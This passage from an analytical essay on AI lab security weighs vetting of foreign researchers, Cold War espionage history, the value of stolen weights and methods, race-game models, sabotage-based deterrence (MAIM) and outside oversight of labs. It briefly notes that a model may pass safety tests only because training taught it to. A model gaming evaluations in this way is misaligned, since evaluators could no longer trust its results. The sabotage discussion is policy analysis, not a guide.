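- The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo repeated checks, including for money problems that might make them easy to bribe.

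The article argues that nationality alone should not decide the result. A lab would instead look for conduct or contacts that suggested a risk.

California law makes some background checks harder. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone, it must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and give the lab only a recommendation. That would keep the evidence secret from spies but make it harder for an innocent applicant to challenge a mistake.

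### How far labs depend on foreign-born researchers

Researchers from abroad have produced many of the ideas that labs now want to protect. Six of the eight people who introduced the transformer were born outside the United States (Kraus, 2025, *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*). Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

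MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which used papers from a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 75% of the top researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China or the US. China accounted for 38% and the US for 37%, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. These figures include universities and don't measure citizenship, so they don't show that 38% of lab staff are Chinese nationals.

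Figures for individual companies are not public. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of them had access to weights, and which jobs were closed to them. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists the questions and gives a deadline of 26 May for written answers.

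On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered the company's own non-citizen employees in the US. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

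ISL5 would require something similar for the most sensitive ideas. RAND would restrict them to people cleared by a single country, such as the US, and the lab would not routinely share them with foreign nationals on its staff. A lab that adopted this rule could lose the help of some of its best researchers on its most sensitive work.

### Discrimination and the loss of talent

Suspicion of foreign researchers has already harmed innocent people. The US government brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, but many collapsed on further investigation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. As companies tightened screening in 2024, PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* noted worries that the scrutiny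 could encourage xenophobia in an industry with many skilled workers of Asian ancestry.

Researchers who feel unwelcome can also take their knowledge elsewhere. Five or ten years ago there were few chances to do leading AI research in China, but Chinese companies and universities have since caught up quickly. Harsh vetting could therefore drive researchers to a rival, along with the knowledge the lab was trying to protect.

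So far, most of the top researchers have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. But those figures predate the June 2026 order and cover people who had already settled in the US. Tougher rules might have more effect on students deciding where to go.

### Does vetting catch spies?

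No published study seems to measure how often vetting catches spies at technology companies. We can infer little from caught spies about how many passed the checks, and a lab can't count people who never applied because they expected to fail vetting. Vetting for security clearances doesn't catch every spy. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two recruited insiders whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention, both held clearances in US government agencies while they spied.

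We also don't know how many spies there are. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in October 2026 that he was 90% sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He wants mandatory background checks and possibly limits on hiring foreigners. The reports of his interview mention no evidence. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, Antena 3 reported.

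If spies are rare, even a fairly accurate check will flag many more innocent people than spies. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom five are spies, and the check flags four of the spies and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 250 innocent people. If it relied on family ties and travel to China, most of those 250 would probably have a Chinese background. The lab could investigate everyone flagged further, but it couldn't fairly fire them based on the first check alone.

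Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, three years before he began copying its files and received a job offer from a Chinese start-up, so a background check when he joined might have found nothing wrong. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insiders, told Mint that a company that verifies someone's identity and then trusts them can miss a threat that develops later.

Later checks could have found more in Ding's case, including a five-month stay in China and a colleague scanning Ding's badge in the US during a later trip. A lab can look for such behaviour in every employee, whatever their nationality. But staff who think they are constantly monitored may stop discussing half-formed ideas.

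An intelligence service can also train an agent long before they apply for a job, and the agent may do nothing suspicious for years. RAND therefore relies mainly on compartments to limit what a spy who has passed every check can learn. At ISL4, a planted researcher should be able to learn the ideas in only one compartment, though that compartment might hold the training recipe.

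## How much does stolen technology help the thief?

A copy of a leading lab's training recipe could save a rival years of work or almost none, depending on what the rival already knows and owns. Nobody has published a reliable measure of how much a thief gained by stealing from a frontier lab. The best evidence comes from the Cold War, because historians and economists have studied the spies' own archives.

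### The Soviet atomic bomb

The best-documented case is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. The two most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The amount of plutonium needed falls with the square of its density, so squeezing the core gets more power from the same fuel.

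The stolen design was especially useful because it used plutonium, which the Soviets could make from poor uranium ore. This helped them get around the Western Allies' attempt to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore. A simpler bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but extracting enough uranium-235 from the Soviets' ore would have been slower and more expensive.

Spies also passed on a lot of ordinary engineering. Fuchs and Hall described ways of separating uranium isotopes, and Russell McNutt supplied plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May provided data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev put the total at about 10,000 technical pages, five times what Linwei Ding took from Google. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were Soviet spies.

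Most of the atomic spies acted out of conviction. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, later accepted money from Soviet intelligence but said he did so to prove his loyalty. Hall was 19 when he offered to spy for the Soviet Union, and said it should not have to face blackmail by the only country with the bomb. Money was a weak motive when the penalty could be decades in prison or death. Money may matter more at AI labs, since Ding's sentence was one day less than a year.

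The project was also in a poor position to catch spies. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job but were hostile to each other, and the project's leaders were busy hiding its cost from Congress. Many of the world's best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the project needed them too much to turn them all away.

### How much time did the Soviets save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By that estimate, which is Holloway's judgement rather than a calculation, spying would have saved two to three years.

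In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved the Soviets any time, because they checked and rechecked everything the spies sent. The leaders of the Soviet bomb project had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed, and a single stolen design might have been American disinformation. Getting the same design from both Fuchs and Hall made disinformation much less likely. Gordin accepts that spying at least "saved much uncertainty".

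Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a working design is usually easier than inventing one. The stolen design also reduced uncertainty. Without it, the Soviets might have had bad luck and needed longer than Holloway expected. Even a short delay might have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. By 1950 he was willing, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out.

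The Soviets could use the stolen material because they already had excellent physicists, chemists and engineers. They also had the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project that the US government released five days after bombing Hiroshima. The report left out many technical details, but Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. The spies' reports then filled some of the gaps.

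### East German spying on Western industry

One bomb project can't show whether stolen technology usually helps the thief. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that what the Soviets stole during the Cold War often led to technical dead ends, and that backward economies struggle to use stolen technology. The best statistical evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared the information these informants sent back with the later performance of East German industry.

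The economists' main source was a Stasi database listing 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, which the economists used to match 151,627 of the items to 16 branches of industry. About two thirds of these concerned computers and electronics.

The economists then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, meaning how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They tested whether industries that received more stolen information over three years caught up faster with West Germany over the next three. In simplified form, they estimated

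change in log(W / E) = ρ × (items received / output) + other factors

where W and E are West and East German productivity in the same industry. The other factors include patent applications and the size of the existing gap. A negative ρ means that spying narrows the gap. In Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, ρ was −0.049. An industry with 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical difference, therefore cut West Germany's productivity relative to its own by about 7%.

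To check whether the Stasi had simply spied more on industries that were about to catch up anyway, the economists repeated the analysis in two ways. One used only the changes in information that came from long-established informants. The other used only the changes that came from informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both gave larger effects than the original analysis. The flow of information also had almost no relationship with how 18 other developed countries performed against West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

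Without spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at about 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version implied a loss of only about 6% without spying, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the model. West German industry was still nearly three times as productive as East German industry despite the spying.

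Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi graded some of its material, and the 2.8% of graded items it rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect. The grades were an imperfect guide, because items rated low also seemed to help more than those rated average.

Industries that were already close to West German standards also gained the most. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each item had about six times the effect it had in the quarter with the second-largest gap. Where the gap was largest, the economists found no clear effect. Engineers who nearly understand a technology can apparently do much more with a stolen document than engineers who are far from understanding it.

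Spying also reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patent applications. OODA Loop quoted Meyersson as saying that spying is "a way to keep up," but not a way to become a world leader. East German engineers copied IBM's 360 computer. Informants later supplied technology and samples for a one-megabit memory chip, but the historian Kristie Macrakis says that espionage reached its limits with this kind of advanced computing. West Germany's productivity lead in computers and electronics grew from 4.8-fold in 1972 to 5.2-fold in 1989. According to the working paper, it would have reached about 6.6-fold without spying.

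### What would stolen weights be worth?

A thief who steals a model's weights can check them by running the model, so they don't need a second source. Using the weights also takes much less expertise than using a half-understood design. Weights could therefore help an organisation with a weak research team far more than stolen documents helped East Germany's most backward industries. The organisation would still need a lot of chips to serve many customers or run thousands of copies at once.

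The competitive advantage from stolen technology doesn't last long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 points of each other, or four months of progress. A developer of one of these ten would have gained only a few months by stealing the best model, while a developer further behind would have gained more.

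Models may now go out of date even faster. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But an old model keeps its skills when a better one appears. If it can find serious flaws in software, it remains dangerous for as long as people use software with such flaws.

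Stolen weights can also help a thief build new models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights may reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The thief could also train another model on the stolen model's answers, without the limits labs place on customers. If the stolen model was good at AI research, it could help develop its own successor, so the thief would still benefit after competing models had caught up with the stolen one.

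### What is a year of insights worth?

Algorithmic insights can stay useful longer than any one set of weights. One way to measure their value is by how much they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, training becomes about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) more efficient each year.

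Ho and colleagues got a higher figure. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, k is how much extra computing power helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computing power. Using three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate k, they got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

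Suppose a leader and a rival trained their current models with the same methods, but the rival had only a tenth of the computing power. The leader then spends a year improving its methods, and the rival steals the results. If the new methods make training 2.8 times as efficient, the rival can now train as if it had 28% of the computing power behind the leader's current model, which narrows the gap from tenfold to about 3.5-fold. If they make it six times as efficient, the gap narrows to 1.7-fold.

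But the leader will use the new methods too. If both train new models with the same amounts of computing power as before, the gap between those models will again be tenfold. Without the theft, a rival that made no progress of its own would have been 28-fold behind, or 60-fold at the higher rate. Stealing the leader's methods thus keeps the rival from falling further behind but doesn't make up for having fewer chips.

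Stolen technology can weaken a policy of denying chips to a rival, much as the stolen plutonium bomb design weakened the attempt to deny the Soviets uranium. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. They credit this efficiency partly to better algorithms, many of which DeepSeek developed itself.

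The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three Llama families gave very different values of k. At the bottom of that range, the stolen insights would not help the rival, while at the top, the rival's next model would be well ahead of the leader's current one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter objected that this estimate depends mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

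A rival with a tenth of the computing power may also get less than the average benefit from each insight. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer architecture at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and suggests that some advances are useful only with a lot of computing power. This makes a stolen recipe harder to check, because a trial on a small model might fail even if the recipe is genuine. The rival would have to risk a large training run, perhaps on one of the altered recipes that RAND suggests labs plant.

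The example also assumes that, without stealing, the rival would learn nothing during the year. In practice it would discover some of the same methods itself and read about others, so the theft would help it less. The rival would also need time to put the stolen methods to use, and the leader may buy more chips in the meantime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If the leader kept up that pace and the rival's computing power stayed the same, the gap between their next models would be 50-fold even after the theft.

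But insights may have become more valuable since these estimates. METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the cause of Anthropic's faster progress, and thought the main reason was AI's help with research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he also said computing power was still an important foundation.

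Anthropic also treats the details of what drove the speed-up as valuable to others. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the company removed much of METR's evidence from the published report partly because revealing those details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic had commercial reasons for secrecy too.

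### Skills that are hard to steal

A lab's success depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot easily put into words. An experienced researcher may be able to tell which experiment is worth running, which data to leave out, or why a training run has started to go wrong. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2016 that doctoral students develop this "taste" partly by watching how their advisers react to ideas.

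A stolen recipe contains the choices that worked, but often not the reasons for them. A rival using different chips or data may have to change the recipe and then find out by trial and error which parts matter. Stolen chat archives and meeting recordings could supply some of the reasons, but the rival still can't ask the experts questions or learn by working beside them.

Tacit knowledge may become easier to steal if AI takes over more of the research, because a model's judgement is stored in its weights and can be copied with them. But according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

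For now, a rival has to get much of this skill from people. The Soviet Union brought two of its Manhattan Project spies, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, to live there, but distrust limited how useful they were. An AI company can hire a competitor's researcher more easily, and often legally.

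## Would better security make an AI race safer?

Theft helps a rival keep up with the leader. Whether that also makes a disaster more likely depends on what the leader would have done with its lead and on how much each side knows about the other.

### Why a secure lead might buy caution

Testing a powerful AI system and fixing its faults takes time. A lab with a one-year lead can spend months on this and still be first, but a two-week lead is too short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same reasoning to countries. If the US had a large enough lead, it could halt dangerous development at home and use the time to negotiate an international halt. With a small lead, it would need China to stop at the same time.

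*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the two countries would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder to cooperate on that research. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

Spying, when it is discovered, can also make rivals more hostile. In 1946 the discovery of Alan Nunn May's spying for the Soviet Union may have made governments less likely to hand control of the atomic bomb to an international body.

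### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

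A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

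s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ / e

In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice, the leader sets its safety at Δ / e, where Δ is its lead. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety.

For example, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If the follower steals enough to halve the lead, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. If the leader then discovers the theft and enmity rises to 0.8, the risk reaches 75%. But with enmity still at 0.5, a theft that cut the lead from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change the risk, because the leader would still take every precaution.

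Theft could also bring new competitors into the race. With μ = 2 and the highest enmity, the formula for teams that know each other's capabilities gives a 42% risk of disaster with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure a real lab's enmity or capability on such a scale. The game also leaves out much of what rivals could do, such as sabotaging each other or asking a government to step in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that provides some evidence for the game's central idea. Participants' position in the race and their rivals' behaviour influenced how often they chose unsafe development, but their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict it.

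That experiment also suggests a drawback of security. Protecting the leader keeps the follower behind, and people who fall behind may take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a larger gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A hostile follower that is far behind may think that being reckless is its only chance.

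In the original game, this recklessness does harm only if the follower wins, because only the winner uses the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, such as during a test. Each side then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. If both sides' precautions matter equally and enmity is 0.9, their formula for teams that don't know their own capabilities gives a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered. Theft could create this situation by giving the loser a dangerous model to run.

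### Can rivals know too much about each other?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

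In a race between two teams, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so a team that cuts corners wins only when both are weak. If the teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader will cut corners when a strong rival is close behind. A spy who reports a rival's progress could therefore raise the risk without stealing anything useful for building AI.

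In the bottom row, where μ is low (cutting corners counts for more than skill) and enmity is moderate, the teams are safer when they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging openness in such cases, and secrecy when skill matters more or enmity is higher. They add that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

The original game leaves no room for luck, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give team i a chance of winning of

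P = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is each team's score, e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and m is how decisive a small advantage is. With m = 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead has a 65% chance of winning. With m = 50, it has a 99% chance.

Armstrong and colleagues found that mutual knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high. In their plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it becomes riskier at m = 6. Even with no luck at all, their formulas give almost identical risks for the two cases in that example, at about 49.5%. The added danger from mutual knowledge therefore exists in theory but can be very small.

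Cold War history offers mixed evidence. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The US built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviets' four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on a lack of reliable information. But the US learned the truth in 1961 and kept building, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles, so ignorance can't explain most of the build-up.

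The launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the US that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the US rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear bombs in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

These results are hard to apply to espionage because a spy usually informs only one side. In the games, all teams know the same amount about each other, so the results do not cover a follower that secretly learns the leader's position. AI labs also sell their models, so rivals can test much of what the labs have achieved. A spy adds most by reporting on unreleased models.

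### When rivals assume the worst

Hiding progress has risks of its own. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

AI companies now have a similar problem. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

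*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would hold back voluntarily. In its game, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can improve its models. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay L, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that breaks the arrangement can therefore build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the other responds. If safety advances at half speed and the delay is a year, that firm gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed work.

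Suppose also that full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, and that firms discount future profits at 20%. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the risk of disaster is the same however far a firm gets ahead of safety. If that risk is 10% a year, the firms can keep holding back as long as the delay is no more than about four years. At 6%, the limit is about eight months. Below 5%, racing is so profitable that no amount of openness helps, and at 15% or above, the firms can hold back however long the delay is.

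Spying can shorten the delay even if the rival wants to stay hidden. By this reasoning, a state that can spy on foreign labs has less reason to fear that it is the only one pausing, so security that keeps its spies out of those labs could make a pause harder to sustain.

Better information doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart after stopping. If news of a rival's decision travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But faster news can tempt each firm to wait until the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can at first make an early stop impossible to sustain, and only very fast detection makes it possible again.

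Espionage is also a poor source of proof. A spy who finds one project can hardly rule out another elsewhere, and a state may suspect that the information its spies obtained was planted, as the Soviets did with stolen bomb designs. Agreed inspections might be more convincing, if a lab could allow them without giving away its secrets.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A more radical proposal relies on states being able to break into each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, because whoever had it might dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage could stop anyone from trying. The paper calls this Mutual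 Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

States would start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks would come next, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, espionage is already easy for states, because an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

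Under this proposal, very strong security would work like a missile shield. The US and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty because each relied on being able to hit back. Similarly, if nobody could watch or hack a lab, a frightened rival could only accept the leader's victory or attack the lab's buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think security that could withstand a superpower is implausible and that trying to build it would be escalatory.

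They still want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence would need security strong enough to stop theft by non-state groups but weak enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's work. This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, roughly where press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic. But if SL3 security lets in a superpower that only wants reassurance, it will also let in any state with similar skills that wants the weights.

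Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI development has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether states could monitor such a line and whether their threats would be believable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argue that rivals' progress may be harder to observe than the proposal assumes. For example, satellites can spot a large data centre but not a new training method that makes it several times more productive.

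Sabotage may also stop working, because each attack shows the victim which weakness to fix. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous AI easier to build. It accepts that deterrence could buy time for safety research but warns that threats could escalate to war, although an unrestrained race carries that danger too.

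In reply to such criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the task is to make those threats more stable. The original proposal suggested spelling out the escalation ladder in advance, improving cyberattacks so that states would not need to resort to bombing, and developing AI inspectors that could check a project without revealing its code.

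This is a good answer to people who find the idea reckless, since refusing to discuss sabotage won't prevent it. It is a weaker answer to the problem of observation, because a state that can't tell how far its rival has got may attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. If the critics are right about this, deterrence depends even more on good intelligence, and strong security would do more harm to deterrence.

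### Stealing a model and watching its progress

Much of the disagreement comes from treating espionage as one activity. Stealing weights or methods shrinks the leader's lead. Observing its progress leaves the lead intact but changes what the rival believes. The protective measures described earlier affect the two differently:

| Measure | Stealing weights | Stealing methods | Observing progress | Sabotage |
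|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Much harder | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Sealed hardware that never releases the weights | Much harder | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Research compartments | Little effect | Harder | Somewhat harder | Somewhat harder |
| No phones or recorders in meetings | Little effect | Harder | Harder | Little effect |
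| Network with no outside connection | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Hidden or underground data centres | Little effect | Little effect | Harder | Much harder |

The first two measures in the table suit someone who wants to stop theft but let rivals see how far a lab has got, because a test score is small enough to get past either of them. Hidden data centres make progress harder to see but don't prevent theft, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an international ban on putting them in bunkers or submarines. During the Cold War, reconnaissance helped states check each other's arsenals without learning how to build the weapons. The later Open Skies treaty let countries fly over each other's territory for the same purpose.

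With AI, learning about a rival's progress is harder to separate from stealing its technology. The surest way to find out what a secret model can do is to steal it and run it. A spy reading a lab's chat channels for test results will also find the methods behind them. And it is hard for a lab to protect its methods without hiding its progress, because staff discuss both in the same meetings and documents.

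### What would a secure leader do with its lead?

The case for security assumes that a leader with time to spare will use it for safety, but the leader might go faster instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and suggests that a frontrunner confident of winning may be more inclined to race. Doubt about who will win can be a reason to hold back, and good security could remove that doubt.

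In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist keeps developing AI until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger. They find that competition pushes development at least that far and often further, which supports protecting the leader. But a monopolist counts only its own losses, as firms do when deciding how much to spend on security, so it may still take more risk than the public would want.

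The leader in an AI race could also develop AI safely and then use it to dominate others. People who fear this may see theft as a safeguard, because a second state with the same technology could resist. But a stolen model could also strengthen a government that is just as likely to abuse it, while adding another developer that may neglect safety.

Security is therefore most likely to make a race safer if the leader has committed to using its lead to proceed more cautiously and others can see it doing so. Otherwise, a foreign government has little reason to believe that the leader's security protects anyone but the leader.

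## Can a lab be closed to spies and open to oversight?

A lab has to let someone outside see its work to show that it is using a lead cautiously, but good security limits who can see that work. Testers, auditors, whistleblowers and safety researchers all need material that a lab would want to keep from a spy.

### Who needs the information that security restricts

Testers often need to do more than talk to the model. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests, so an evaluator wants to know how the lab trained it. METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic's pace of development, thinks outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). At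 RAND's higher insight security levels, most employees would not have that access.

Suppose again that each person who knows an idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year. Adding six evaluators to a compartment of 50 people would only raise the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.4%. But evaluators who work across several compartments could leak several ideas, and some evaluators work with competing labs. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

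A whistleblower who copies documents for a regulator leaves much the same traces as a thief. Monitoring staff, banning personal devices and hiding markers in documents would help a lab find either one.

Safety research suffers too, because a useful paper often has to describe how a lab trains and monitors its models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that competing labs learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. She says these documents already leave out much of the detail another lab would need to copy a safety practice. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

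Fear of spies does not explain all the information that labs withhold or delay. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

### How the Manhattan Project hid from Congress

The Manhattan Project's leaders were better at hiding it from American politicians than from Soviet spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises the historian Alex Wellerstein's finding that the project's security staff wanted to stop spying by Germany and its allies, and by wartime partners such as the Soviet Union. They also wanted to keep the project's scientists from understanding it as a whole and, more importantly, to keep politicians and the public from learning that it existed. They broadly succeeded in all these aims except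 stopping Soviet spying.

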